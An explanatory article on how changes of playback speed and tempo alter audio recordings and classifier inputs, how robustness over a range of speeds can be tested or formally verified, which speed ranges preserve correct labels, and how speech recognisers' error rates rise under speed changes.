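# Audio classifiers and changes of playback speed: robustness and formal verification

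## What does a change of playback speed do to a recording and to a classifier's input?

An audio classifier is a program that assigns a sound recording one label from a fixed list. In keyword spotting, the list holds a few spoken words, such as "yes" and "stop", and the clips last about one second. Other classifiers identify a type of sound, such as a siren or a dog's bark, or distinguish genuine voices from synthetic ones. Most are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure fits to labelled examples. If someone plays the word "stop" five percent faster, a listener still hears "stop", but almost all the numbers in the network's input change, and nothing in the network's construction guarantees that it will assign the same label.

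### Speed and tempo

A digital recording, or waveform, is a list of numbers called samples. Each sample gives the sound pressure at the microphone at one instant, and the sampling rate is the number of samples per second. Speech systems commonly use 16,000 Hz, so a one-second clip has 16,000 samples. Samples can represent frequencies only up to half the sampling rate, here 8,000 Hz, which is called the Nyquist frequency.

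If s(t) is the sound pressure at time t, playing the recording at α times its original speed produces s(αt). The recording speeds up when α is above 1 and slows down when α is below 1. An event at time t moves to time t/α, so the duration is divided by α. A pure tone sin(2πft) becomes sin(2παft), so its frequency changes from f to αf, and every other frequency in the recording is also multiplied by α. In semitones, of which there are twelve to each doubling of frequency, every component shifts by the same amount, 12·log2(α). This is 0.84 semitone at α = 1.05 and 1.65 semitones at α = 1.1. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) defines a speed change in the same way, but its text gives the frequency factor as 1/α instead of the α that follows from s(αt).

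Changing the playback speed of a record or tape unavoidably changes both its duration and its pitch (Driedger, 2011). Digital software reproduces this effect by resampling, which means computing a new list of samples from the old one. *Data Augmentation for Children's Speech Recognition* (Chen, Na and colleagues, 2020) resamples adult speech with the "speed" command of SoX, a free audio program, to bring it closer to children's speech. Speeding up a recording of an adult raises the pitch of the voice and also the resonances of the mouth and throat, which normally depend on body size. A speaker who merely talks at a higher pitch leaves those resonances roughly where they were, and so could hardly imitate the effect of a speed change.

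A tempo change also shortens or lengthens the recording, but it keeps the pitch. SoX has a separate "tempo" command for it. Because people call both operations a change of "speed" in everyday talk, it is easy to confuse test results for one with results for the other.

### How software changes the tempo and keeps the pitch

Changing a recording's speed without changing its pitch is called time-scale modification. The simplest method, overlap-add, cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, fades each frame in and out with a smooth curve (a window), spaces the frames differently and adds them up. If the frames start every 10.5 ms in the original and every 10 ms in the result, the new recording plays 1.05 times as fast. The waveform within each frame keeps its original speed, so the pitch stays the same.

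Each frame is now 0.5 ms closer to its neighbour, which is 0.22 of a cycle for a 440 Hz tone. The two copies of the tone therefore no longer line up where the frames overlap, and they partly cancel, so a steady tone comes out with a flutter. At α ≈ 1.11, with the same output spacing, the copies would be half a cycle apart and would cancel completely in the middle of the overlap.

WSOLA (waveform-similarity-based overlap-add), the algorithm behind SoX's "tempo" command, repairs this by letting each cut slide a little:

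1. It places a frame in the output and notes how the original recording continued after that frame.
2. It goes to the point in the original where the next cut would fall and searches a few milliseconds to either side.
3. It takes the stretch whose shape best matches the natural continuation, adds it to the output, and starts again.

For a single voice this works well, because one small shift realigns the whole repeating pattern. Several simultaneous notes have different periods, so no single shift aligns them all and phase jumps remain. When the recording is slowed down, two successive frames may both contain the same click or drum hit, and the listener hears it twice. When it is sped up, the click or hit may fall between frames and be lost. These errors matter for a classifier that tells a "t" from a "d" by a burst of a few milliseconds, because that burst may be doubled or missing.

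The phase vocoder works on frequencies instead. Ma and Yu (2018), in *Language Identification with Deep Bottleneck Features*, apply one to speech sampled at 16,000 Hz. They cut the signal into frames of 2,048 samples (128 ms) and compute each frame's Fourier transform, which gives the strength and phase (position in the cycle) of each frequency component. They adjust the phases but not the strengths, transform each frame back, and add the frames together at intervals of 512 samples. The speed factor α is the input spacing divided by the output spacing, so α = 1.2 requires input frames about 614 samples apart.

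The method's main step is adjusting the phases. The algorithm estimates the exact frequency in each narrow band from the change of phase between two successive input frames. It then advances the phase by as much as a tone of that frequency would advance over the new frame spacing. Each band continues smoothly from frame to frame, but the phase relation between bands within a frame is lost. In a click, all frequencies peak at the same moment, so when the bands' phases drift by different amounts, the click spreads out over the frame. *Phase Vocoder Done Right* (2022) traces the typical artefacts (smeared attacks, an echo, a loss of "presence") to this problem, which engineers call a loss of vertical phase coherence. An improved version ties the phases around each spectral peak to the phase of the peak, but it still generally fails on percussive sounds.

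The severity of these artefacts depends on the factor α. According to *Extreme Audio Time Stretching using Neural Synthesis* (2022), they become severe when a sound is stretched to four times its length or more (α ≤ 0.25). Changes of a few percent cause much milder artefacts. But Driedger found no algorithm that reliably avoids them, so a classifier that fails on a tempo-changed clip may be failing because of the artefacts rather than the tempo. Plain resampling does not create this ambiguity.

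### Time warps and the values between samples

Speed can vary within a recording, as when a speaker rushes one syllable and drags the next, or a worn tape wobbles. Andén and Mallat (2013), in *Deep Scattering Spectrum*, write such a time warp as s(t − τ(t)), where τ(t) is the displacement in time at each moment. The speed factor at time t is then 1 − τ′(t), where τ′ is the rate of change of τ. They require |τ′(t)| < 1, which keeps the local speed between 0 and 2, so the recording never plays backwards. A constant τ only delays the recording. A uniform speed change by a factor α corresponds to τ(t) = (1 − α)t, so the displacement grows steadily over the clip.

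Andén and Mallat measure the size of a warp by the largest value of |τ′(t)|. A five percent speed-up therefore has size 0.05 regardless of the clip's length, although the last sounds of a minute-long clip arrive nearly three seconds early. This measure is sensible for changes in pitch, but the accumulated displacement also matters for a classifier that depends on a word being at a certain place in its input.

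Any warp requires values that the recording does not contain. At α = 1.05, sample 10 of the new clip should equal the old signal at position 10.5, halfway between two samples. Linear interpolation takes a weighted average of the two neighbours. At position k + r, with r between 0 and 1, the value is (1 − r)·s[k] + r·s[k+1]. This rule takes little computation and is simple enough to write into a neural network. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, a 2026 paper on proofs about transformed inputs, uses it for its time warps.

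Linear interpolation is also inaccurate for high frequencies. Halfway between two samples, it takes their average, which multiplies the amplitude of a tone of frequency f by cos(πf/16,000). A 440 Hz tone loses 0.4 percent of its amplitude, a 4,000 Hz tone 29 percent and a 7,000 Hz tone about 80 percent. Near a sample there is almost no loss. At α = 1.05, the position relative to the old samples repeats every 20 samples, so the high frequencies get quieter and louder hundreds of times per second. Good resamplers avoid this by weighting many neighbours instead of two.

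Speeding up a recording can also cause aliasing, in which frequencies pushed above the Nyquist limit turn into lower ones. Suppose the 440 Hz tone has overtones at 880 Hz, 1,320 Hz and so on, as a sung or played note does. The eighteenth harmonic lies at 7,920 Hz, and at α = 1.05 it should move to 8,316 Hz. Samples taken at 16,000 Hz cannot represent that frequency, so the output instead contains a tone at 16,000 − 8,316 = 7,684 Hz, which was not in the original sound. To prevent this, the resampler must first apply a low-pass filter, called an anti-aliasing filter, that removes everything above 8,000/α, here about 7,619 Hz. Slowing down needs no such filter, but it leaves the top of the spectrum empty, with nothing above 7,600 Hz at α = 0.95.

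### From the waveform to the classifier's input

Some networks take the waveform directly. More often, according to Google Research's *SpecAugment*, a program first converts it into a log-mel spectrogram, a table of sound energy by short time frame and frequency band. Dugelay and colleagues write such a system as two functions in sequence, an extractor that computes features and a classifier that uses them to decide. This division is useful here because each step of the extraction can increase or reduce the effect of a speed change before it reaches the network.

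The table shows how both operations, at α = 1.05, affect a one-second clip sampled at 16,000 Hz that contains a 440 Hz tone with its overtones and a click at 0.80 s. This value of α is within the range from 0.9 to 1.1 that Ko, Peddinti and colleagues (2015) used to train speech recognisers in *Audio Augmentation for Speech Recognition*.

| | Original | Speed change | Tempo change |
|---|---|---|---|
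| Length in samples | 16,000 | about 15,238 | about 15,238 |
| Samples left to fill | 0 | about 762 | about 762 |
| Tone | 440 Hz | 462 Hz | 440 Hz |
| Tenth harmonic | 4,400 Hz | 4,620 Hz | 4,400 Hz |
| Time of the click | 0.80 s | about 0.76 s | about 0.76 s |

**Fixed length.** Many networks accept only inputs of one size, so software must fill the missing 762 samples. It commonly adds zeros at the end; Ma and Yu repeat the features of short clips until the block is full. With zeros at the end, the click arrives 38 ms early. With half of the zeros at each end, it arrives only 14 ms early, but a sound from the beginning of the clip arrives late. Slowing down makes the clip too long. At α = 0.95 it grows to about 16,842 samples, and cropping the end discards the last 50 ms of the original. If the speaker was still pronouncing the final "p" of "stop", the crop removes part of the evidence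 for the label. These effects are the same for speed and tempo changes.

**Spectrogram.** The short-time Fourier transform cuts the clip into overlapping frames and computes the energy at each frequency in each frame. Ma and Yu's classifier uses 25 ms frames that start 10 ms apart, so the one-second clip yields 98 frames. After the speed-up, the first 93 frames contain only signal, the next three mix signal and zeros, and the last two contain only zeros. The click moves by nearly four frames.

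A tempo change should only stretch or compress a recording in time. Ellis (2013), in *Music Signal Processing*, presents the phase vocoder as a way to stretch the spectrogram along the time axis without changing the frequencies. When Ma and Yu scaled the spectrograms of one utterance at α = 0.8, 1 and 1.2 to the same width, the three looked very similar. However, they compared the spectrograms by eye, which would be unlikely to reveal a slightly smeared attack.

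A speed change also shifts energy along the frequency axis, and shifts high frequencies further. Frames of 25 ms resolve frequencies in steps of 40 Hz. A 5% increase in speed shifts the 440 Hz tone by 22 Hz, about half a step. It shifts the tenth harmonic by 220 Hz, to exactly midway between the old tenth and eleventh harmonics, where the original spectrogram had almost no energy. Andén and Mallat prove that the magnitude of the Fourier transform is unstable under such shifts. They call a representation Φ stable if there is one constant C such that, for every signal s and every warp, the distance between Φ(s) and Φ of the warped signal is at most C times the size of the warp times the norm of s. A speed change of size ε shifts a component at frequency ω by ε·ω. However small ε is, a high enough harmonic shifts by more than its own width, so its old and new peaks do not overlap. No single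 C can therefore hold for all signals, and high-frequency spectrogram values are unstable for the same reason.

**Mel bands.** The next step adds up the energy within bands that are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly matching how human hearing resolves pitch. Above about 1,000 Hz, a band's width is proportional to its centre frequency ω and can be written as ω/Q, so a larger Q means narrower bands. A component that moves by ε·ω therefore moves by a fraction εQ of its band's width, whatever its frequency. Andén and Mallat show that the mel spectrogram satisfies the stability condition, with a constant proportional to Q. In the example, with 40 bands spread evenly over the mel scale up to 8,000 Hz, the tenth harmonic moves five and a half steps of the spectrogram but only about 0.7 of the distance between neighbouring mel bands. The 440 Hz tone moves about 0.3 of that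 distance.

Averaging over frequency loses detail, because a band's value shows how much energy the band holds but not where within the band it lies. It also does little to offset changes in timing. Andén and Mallat note that a spectrogram hardly changes under a delay much shorter than its window. With a 25 ms window, this holds for the early part of the example clip, but from about half a second onwards the displacement exceeds the whole window.

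Ko and colleagues observe that a speed change approximately shifts the whole pattern by a fixed distance in the upper part of the mel scale, because the scale is nearly logarithmic there. On an exactly logarithmic axis, changing the speed by a factor α would shift every frequency f by the same distance, since log(αf) = log f + log α. Dugelay and colleagues base their detector of AI-generated music on this identity.

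**Logarithm.** Taking the logarithm of each band's energy reduces the difference between loud and soft sounds but magnifies small differences near silence. An energy of one millionth becomes about −13.8, and zero has no logarithm, so programs set a small positive minimum for the energy. The two frames of pure padding, though inaudible, can therefore cause some of the largest changes in the table. So can the gap at the top of a slowed recording's frequency range. Ko and colleagues noticed that slowed speech leaves some of the highest mel bands with very little energy, and they report no harm from it in practice. But their recognisers were trained on such speech, and a classifier trained without examples of an empty top band might react differently.

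Many systems replace each frame's log-mel values with mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which describe the profile across the bands as a sum of cosine waves, from broad to fine. Shifting the profile along the bands affects the fine waves much more than the broad ones. For a shift of 0.7 of a band in a set of 40, the phase of the first cosine changes by about 3 degrees and that of the twelfth by about 38. Apart from its artefacts, a tempo change moves each frame's coefficients to another frame without changing them. Some systems also use the differences between successive frames, which are about five percent larger at α = 1.05 because the same mouth movement takes less time.

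A tempo change alters a log-mel input along the time axis, while a speed change alters it along both the time and frequency axes. The speed change does not necessarily cause more errors, because that depends on what the network has learned to rely on.

### Testing some speeds and proving a range

Researchers who want a guarantee about a classifier usually start from local robustness, which means that the classifier gives the same label to every input in a stated neighbourhood of a given input. In the standard version, which *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* sets out, each number in the input can change independently by a small amount. A network N is robust at an input x with tolerance ε if N(x′) = N(x) for every x′ in which each number is within ε of the corresponding number in x. If x is the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and ε is 0.5, the first number can be anything from 0.5 to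 1.5, the second anything from 1.5 to 2.5, and so on, in every combination.

That neighbourhood suits faint noise but not a speed change. The 440 Hz tone and its sped-up 462 Hz version start together, but after 23 ms, or about 364 samples, they are half a cycle apart, so one is at a crest when the other is at a trough. A tolerance wide enough to include the faster clip would have to be about twice the tone's amplitude. It would also include any noise up to that level, even noise loud enough to mask the word, so no classifier could give the same label to every clip in the neighbourhood. A more useful neighbourhood contains only the clips s(αt) for α in some interval, say from 0.95 to 1.05, so a single number determines each clip. The claim to prove is that N gives the same label for all α in that interval.

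The obvious way to test such a claim is to produce the clip at 21 speeds, in steps of 0.005, and run the classifier on each. A single wrong label would refute the claim, but 21 correct labels would not prove it, because the speeds in between are untested. From one tested speed to the next, the tone near the end of the clip shifts by about two full cycles. A finer grid would make these gaps smaller but would still leave some speeds untested.

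If the set of changes is finite, it is enough to test them all. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) does this with a network that computes in brief pulses. The study runs the classifier on every change in a finite list for each utterance and keeps every prediction, whereas an earlier search by Seong and colleagues could stop at the first failure. The complete record shows how often the classifier fails on each utterance, as well as whether it fails at all. The results are exact for the listed changes but don't cover changes between them.

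A range of speeds is continuous, so a guarantee for all of it has to come from reasoning about the network's arithmetic. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property for every input in a set or to find a counterexample. Its proof would cover α = 1.0025 as well as α = 1.005, but only for the set of inputs as specified, which depends on the details of the signal processing. For example, a proof about clips resampled by linear interpolation, with zeros at the end, does not automatically extend to the same word at the same speed from a better resampler.

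## Which speed changes leave the correct label unchanged?

A proof that a classifier gives one label for every speed factor α from 0.95 to 1.05 is useful only if one label is correct over that whole range. The range matters in ordinary tests too, because a wrong answer means very little if the clip runs so fast that nobody can make out the word. Whoever picks the range therefore needs to know how far real recordings stray from their original speed, and how far they can stray before the correct label changes.

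### Where speed changes come from

The hardware figures below are rules of thumb, while those for film, records and sampling rates follow from arithmetic.

| Source | Typical α | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched or drifting clocks | within 0.0001 of 1 | duration and pitch |
| Tape machine or turntable running off speed | 0.97 to 1.03 | duration and pitch |
| Film shot at 24 frames per second, shown at 25 | 1.042 | duration and pitch, unless corrected |
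| Sampling rates of 44,100 and 48,000 Hz confused | 0.919 or 1.088 | duration and pitch |
| Record played at 45 instead of 33⅓ turns per minute, or the reverse | 1.35 or 0.74 | duration and pitch |
| Sampling rates of 8,000 and 16,000 Hz confused | 0.5 or 2 | duration and pitch |
| Speed setting in a media player | 0.5 to 2 | usually duration only |
| Edits meant to evade content matching | often 0.95 to 1.05, with no fixed limit | either |

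Clock errors hardly matter for short clips. The quartz clocks in ordinary sound hardware are off by tens of parts per million. At fifty parts per million, a one-second clip drifts by less than one sample, and an hour-long recording drifts by 0.18 seconds.

Wrong metadata does far more damage. A sound file's header contains the sampling rate, and if a program records at 44,100 Hz but writes 48,000 into the header, the player runs through the samples too quickly and the pitch rises by about one and a half semitones. These errors take only a few fixed values, so a tester can try each one. Tape errors and evasive edits can take any value, so a guarantee for a whole range is more useful for them. People who alter music to evade automatic matching still want an audience to enjoy it, so they tend to keep the change to a few percent, but they can try one speed after another until the match fails.

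### Why a fast talker differs from a fast recording

People vary in speed much more than machines do. Zeng, Yin and Wang (2015), in *Learning Speech Rate in Speech Recognition*, measured speaking rates in nearly 200,000 Chinese utterances from online applications. Most fell between 4 and 10 phones (individual speech sounds) per second, with a long tail of faster ones. If 7 is the typical rate, most utterances were between about 0.57 and 1.43 times that rate. Zeng and colleagues note that speakers differ and that one person's rate changes between utterances, and even within one, with emotion or surroundings. But their counts pool all speakers, so they don't show how much of the variation is between people and how much is within one person's speech. The rate of a short utterance also depends on which words it contains.

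A uniform change of α between 0.57 and 1.43 does not reproduce all this, because people who speak faster do not shorten everything equally. *Don't speak too fast!* (Guiraud, Bedoin and colleagues, 2018) summarises the phonetic findings: in English and French, vowels shrink more than consonants, and in English, unstressed syllables shrink more than stressed ones. Pauses also get shorter, the movements of the tongue and lips overlap more, and some sounds disappear.

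Hurried speakers usually shorten vowels proportionally more than consonants. In an example with invented figures, a speaker might shorten "stop" from 400 ms to 320 ms by cutting the consonants from 250 ms to 220 ms and the vowel from 150 ms to 100 ms. The local speed factor is then about 1.14 in the consonants and 1.5 in the vowel. A uniform speed change with α = 1.25 also gives 320 ms, but with 200 ms of consonants and 120 ms of vowel. Matching the hurried version would require a time warp whose speed varies within the word, and even that would match only the timing.

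Talking faster also changes the spectrum. Zeng and colleagues stretched the spectrogram of a quickly spoken "test" to the length of a slow one and found the two clearly different, with more visible resonances in the slow vowel. They compared only two recordings, by eye, but the result fits the account of overlapping movements. Speeding up a recording raises all the resonances together, which a hurried speaker does not do, so a tempo change imitates fast talking better, though still roughly.

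In experiments by Esther Janse that Guiraud and colleagues describe, people detected speech sounds more easily in uniformly compressed speech than in either natural fast speech or speech compressed unevenly to copy a fast talker's syllable timing. Janse (2000), in *Intelligibility of time-compressed speech*, likewise reports that an earlier attempt to bring compressed speech closer to natural fast timing had not made it more intelligible. *Economy of Effort or Maximum Rate of Information?* offers the likely explanation that fast speakers reach the limits of how quickly they can articulate and miss their targets, while compressed speech keeps every sound the speaker made at an unhurried pace. For the same reason, a classifier that copes with uniform speed changes may still fail on people who talk fast.

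### How much compression listeners tolerate

Gransier, Peeters and Wouters (2023), in *The importance of temporal-fine structure to perceive time-compressed speech*, used an algorithm to shorten recordings of Dutch sentences without changing their pitch. Fourteen young adults heard the sentences in quiet, through headphones, in one ear. They repeated each sentence aloud and were scored on the share of keywords they got right.

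| α | Syllables per second | Keywords correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 100% |
| 2.5 | 6.6 | 99.8% |
| about 6 | 15.6 | 41.9% |

The average in the last row hides a wide spread, from 12.5 to 84.4 percent.

The tolerance of α = 2.5 is large, but it applies to very slow, clear speech from a test for users of cochlear implants (devices that stimulate the hearing nerve electrically). Everyday speech runs at about five syllables per second, so it would reach 6.6 syllables per second at α ≈ 1.3. Gransier and colleagues also cite earlier work in which young listeners got only half the words right at 11 to 16 syllables per second, which for everyday speech would mean α between about 2.2 and 3.2. These conversions are rough, since clear speech compressed to a given rate is not the same as ordinary speech compressed to that rate.

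Other experiments point to similar limits. Bratt found that intelligibility fell with increasing compression and dropped dramatically when 70 percent of the duration was removed (α ≈ 3.3). One-syllable words scored below everyday test sentences at every compression level, presumably because context helps listeners guess the words. Keyword spotting lacks that context, so limits measured with sentences are too generous for it. Practice and age also affect how well listeners cope with compression. Guiraud and colleagues cite a study in which ten sentences at α ≈ 2.2 were enough to improve listeners' recall. *The recognition of time-compressed speech as a function of age* reports that middle-aged and older listeners lost more accuracy than young ones as compression increased, whether they heard through a cochlear implant or a simulation of one.

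Listeners seem to tolerate more slowing down than speeding up. In *Intelligibility of time-expanded speech with normally hearing and elderly subjects*, Korabic, Freeman and Church (1978) stretched single words by 30, 60 and 100 percent (α ≈ 0.77, 0.63 and 0.5). Fifteen young adults recognised the stretched words as well as the originals, even at quiet levels.

Sped-up speech may still contain the information needed to identify a word when listeners can no longer understand it. At α ≈ 6, Gransier and colleagues cut the sentences into syllables and put 100 ms of silence after each. Understanding improved significantly, although the syllables were as short as before. A classifier could in principle recognise words at speeds people cannot follow. The correct label may therefore stay the same somewhat beyond the limits of human understanding, but a test at those speeds is no longer obviously fair.

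A bigger gap in this evidence is that time compression of this kind does not change pitch. The experiments therefore test the change of duration but provide little evidence about a true speed change, which also shifts the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another.

### The ranges that machine-learning studies choose

Ko and colleagues trained with speed factors from 0.9 to 1.1, a common range for mild variation. *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance* (Jeong, 2026), a study of how neural networks that summarise sounds respond to alterations, uses the same range for tempo changes. For pitch, Jeong treats shifts of one or two semitones as natural variation and shifts of four to eight as tending to change what the source seems to be. A speed change shifts pitch by two semitones when α ≈ 0.89 or 1.12, and by four when α ≈ 0.79 or 1.26.

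Jeong ran no listening test and says one is needed. The study supports its boundary with the responses of the networks, which responded fairly uniformly within two semitones and diverged at four to eight. But a network's response cannot show where people hear a different source, and the boundary is supposed to be a test of the network.

Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, test a detector of synthetic voices on tempo changes with α from 0.75 to 1.35 and, separately, on pitch shifts of up to six semitones up or down. Both ranges are wider than those used in training (0.8 to 1.25, and four semitones). They assume that these changes preserve the label and do not check this with listeners.

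The tempo range looks defensible for words, because even at α = 1.35, everyday speech stays well below the rates at which young listeners miss half the words. A speed change over the same range would also shift the pitch by up to about five semitones in each direction, and no experiment described here tests that combination of tempo and pitch changes.

On this evidence, 0.9 to 1.1 times the original speed is a reasonable default range for keyword spotting. It covers every accidental cause in the table except a record played at the wrong speed and a doubled or halved sampling rate, and it shifts the pitch by less than two semitones. It does not represent the variation in human speaking rates well, and a wider range wouldn't either.

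### Labels that depend on speed or pitch

A speed change is more likely to alter the correct label when the word list contains words that listeners tell apart by timing. *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (Tuttösí, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Japanese *kado*, which means "corner" with a short first vowel and "card" with a long one, with duration as the main cue. In English, the speed of the opening transition helps to separate "ba" from "wa". Listeners judge such durations against the surrounding speech, and a uniform speed change alters both together, so the label is partly protected when the word is heard in a sentence. A clip of a single word gives listeners much less speech for comparison.

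The same study changed the timing of the speech before the word and of the word itself in opposite directions, by factors of up to 1.5 and 2. French speakers' recognition of the English word "peel" rose from 76.8 percent to 98.4 or fell to 43.2, depending on the direction. Native English speakers listening in quiet were unaffected. The correct label for a borderline vowel may therefore depend on the listener.

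In music, the label may be the tempo itself, in which case the classifier's answer should scale with α. A track at 120 beats per minute plays at 126 when α = 1.05, and a tempo classifier that still answers 120 is wrong. Dance style labels tolerate larger changes. Competition rules put the rumba at 25 to 27 bars per minute and the cha-cha-chá at 30 to 32, so a rumba at 27 has to run about 11 percent faster to reach the cha-cha-chá range, and its rhythm may still identify it as a rumba. Pitch labels tolerate very little change in speed. A note exactly in tune gets a new name once it moves by half a semitone, at α ≈ 0.972 or 1.029, whereas a tempo change doesn't affect its pitch.

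Whether a machine-fault label stays correct depends on what other information the classifier receives. A damaged bearing produces a tone at a fixed multiple of the shaft's rotation rate. For example, the tone might be 90 Hz for a shaft turning 25 times per second, a ratio of 3.6. At α = 1.05 the tone moves to 94.5 Hz. If the recording also contains the hum of the shaft, the hum shifts by the same factor and the ratio stays at 3.6. If the rotation rate instead comes from a separate sensor that reads 25 turns per second, the ratio becomes 3.78, which may match a different fault or none. The speed change can also make the label "running too fast" correct when it wasn't before.

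It is less clear which speed changes preserve emotion labels. Quick, high-pitched speech tends to sound excited, so a large enough speed change could make a calm recording sound agitated. None of the work described here measures how large that change must be, so the range 0.9 to 1.1 is only a guess for emotion labels.

For speaker identity, the answer depends on what the label means. If it means who produced the recording, it stays correct at any α, but if it means whose voice the recording sounds like, it may become wrong after quite a small change. *PSVRF (2022)* treats pitch scaling as a disguise and, to protect speaker verification systems, presents a method that estimates the amount of scaling from the altered voice alone and then reverses it. The labels "genuine" and "synthetic" are ambiguous in the same way. A real voice shifted by six semitones still comes from a person, but software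 has altered it heavily, and a bank might well want its detector to flag it.

### Realism and the worst case

Research on robustness has mostly used additive noise, often crafted by an algorithm to cause an error. In *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues object that such noise rarely occurs naturally and that people judge it to be artificial. They search instead for harmful filters, which make each frequency band louder or softer by a constant amount, much as a different microphone would. Although nobody expects an attacker in most applications, they argue that an adversarial search can still measure how robust a model is.

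That argument is easier to accept for speed changes than for noise. Crafted noise succeeds by changing thousands of sample values in a specific combination, which random hiss will practically never produce. A speed change has a single parameter, α, and a faulty tape machine can produce any value near 1. The failing values may still be rare. If a classifier fails on a clip only for α between 1.0312 and 1.0313, a speed drawn evenly from 0.95 to 1.05 falls in that range once in a thousand times. This hardly matters for a voice-controlled lamp, but it does for a filter that someone is trying to evade, because that person can keep trying different speeds.

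A worst-case speed change can be unlikely, but it must leave the correct label unchanged. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* presents time warping as natural variation that should not affect the prediction, which is fair for mild warps. But its toy example of a wave-shaped warp turns the samples 1, 2, 3, 4 into 1, 4, 3, 2, so the last three play backwards. Reversing a whole syllable this way could turn it into a different syllable, which would change the correct label.

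## How many errors do speed changes cause in speech and sound classifiers?

Most measurements come from speech recognition, in which a program writes out the words of a recording instead of picking one label from a short list. In most of these tests, the smallest speed changes are factors of about 0.8 and 1.2, so they provide little direct evidence about the range from 0.9 to 1.1, which covers nearly all accidental speed changes. Beyond that range, systems differ widely. At α = 1.5, one recogniser in a 2026 test makes five times as many errors as at the original speed, while another makes less than 50% more.

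The standard measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "turn the kitchen light off" and the program writes "turn the chicken light", it has made two errors in five words, a rate of 40 percent. A keyword spotter can also confuse "kitchen" with "chicken", but it has no surrounding sentence it can use to correct the mistake.

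### Speech recognisers up to 2024

In *Analyzing Robustness of End-to-End Neural Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Rajendran and Zou (2022) plotted word error rate against speed for networks trained first on untranscribed speech and then on transcribed speech. They resampled the audio, so duration and pitch changed together. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, the curves are roughly U-shaped, with errors rising on both sides of the original speed. The HuBERT network was more robust to the changes than wav2vec2 but took about 25 percent longer to run.

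The two networks in that comparison also differ in size and training data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of their design. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) lists this version of HuBERT with 317 million parameters and 60,000 hours of training speech, and this version of wav2vec2 with 95 million parameters and 960 hours. Size probably isn't the whole explanation, because DistilHuBERT, a compressed HuBERT, also beat wav2vec2 on a second collection, TIMIT. But Rajendran and Zou call the word error rates on TIMIT unremarkable, since it has a limited vocabulary and was built for recognising individual speech sounds.

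Shah and colleagues tested many more recognisers, with speed changes and tempo changes as separate conditions. Both conditions used α = 0.5, 0.625, 0.75 and 0.875 for slowing down and 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 2 for speeding up. Shah and colleagues plot the results for each condition but tabulate only the average over a category called special effects, which contains speed, tempo and pitch changes in both directions and five other effects, such as extra bass and chorus. The table gives that average for English speech. Each score is the increase in word error rate, scaled by how much each effect degrades the sound, so it is not a percentage.

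| Recogniser | Word error rate on clean speech | Score for special effects (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 8.0% | 2.8 |
| Parakeet RNN-T, 1.1 billion parameters | 5.9% | 6.4 |
| Canary, 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 15.0 |
| HuBERT XL | 8.4% | 20.8 |
| Whisper base | 9.6% | 22.5 |
| wav2vec2 large | 9.7% | 24.1 |

Accuracy on clean speech is a poor guide to these scores. Nvidia's Canary led a public ranking of recognisers at the time, yet in the plots for individual effects it is much more sensitive to speed and pitch changes than the larger versions of OpenAI's Whisper. Shah and colleagues note that OpenAI used hardly any artificial alterations in training Whisper, and suspect that the training recordings already contained altered sound, for instance from films and music. Such recordings cannot be sufficient, because Whisper base was trained on the same 680,000 hours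 and scores about as badly as HuBERT. On LibriSpeech alone, the score falls from 26.1 for the smallest Whisper to 1.6 for the largest, so a network apparently also needs enough capacity to benefit from varied recordings.

The scaling may understate errors at mild speeds. It divides the added errors by the average of two automatic ratings of lost sound quality, where higher means worse. PESQ, which compares the altered clip with the original, gives nearly the same score to a slowdown to α = 0.875 (85.7) as to a slowdown to half speed (86.2). The other rating, which uses only the altered clip, rises from 17.6 at α = 0.875 to 66.7 at half speed. PESQ therefore raises the divisor for the mild slowdown, and errors there add less to the score than they arguably should.

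### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *PAREDA*, Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026) recorded researchers talking about scientific papers and tested three recognisers on the recordings at 1.5 times the original speed. The table gives word error rates for the Australian and the Indian speaker.

| Recogniser | Australian, α = 1 | Australian, α = 1.5 | Indian, α = 1 | Indian, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper (through OpenAI's online service) | 18.2% | 26.0% | 9.6% | 14.8% |
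| Phi-4 | 8.6% | 20.8% | 9.0% | 16.2% |
| CrisperWhisper | 5.1% | 25.6% | 4.1% | 17.1% |

The large differences between models at the original speed mostly disappear. CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper for word-for-word transcripts, goes from clearly the best to no better than the others. The test may exaggerate this decline. Jin and colleagues made the reference transcripts by correcting CrisperWhisper's output by hand, and a corrector may leave a doubtful word unchanged. This would make CrisperWhisper look better than it is on the original recordings.

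Each accent has only one speaker, and Jin and colleagues don't state whether the faster versions kept their pitch. Still, α = 1.5 is well below the speed at which young listeners miss half the words of everyday speech, so a word error rate above 20 percent is more likely to come from a weakness of the recogniser than from unrecognisable words. For the Australian speaker, all three recognisers made more errors on the sped-up speech than in loud background noise, but for the Chinese speaker, two of the three did worse in the noise.

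Slowing speech down can reduce errors. Tuttösí and colleagues gave Whisper sentences with easily confused target words and little context. Stretching each sentence throughout reduced the error rate from 21.4 to 16.4 percent on target words and from 17.1 to 16.0 percent over whole sentences. The evidence is thin, since the effect barely reached statistical significance for sentences with one target word. The timing changes also raised the share of errors in which Whisper wrote neither of the two confusable words. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every recogniser makes its fewest errors at α = 1.

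More recent tests concern audio language models, which take sound as input and answer questions about it. *PolySpeech-100* (2026) reports the accuracy of four openly available models at α = 0.8 and 1.2, with pitch and duration changing together. Speed changes generally did less harm than noise. The most notable exception was Fun-Audio-Chat, which lost 8.8 percentage points on dialects at the faster setting. *PolySpeech-100* attributes this to temporal compression making accents harder to recognise. But α = 1.2 also raises the pitch by about 3.2 semitones and shifts the resonances that distinguish vowels, and vowels carry much of an accent. Without a test that changes tempo alone, the change in pitch could equally be the cause.

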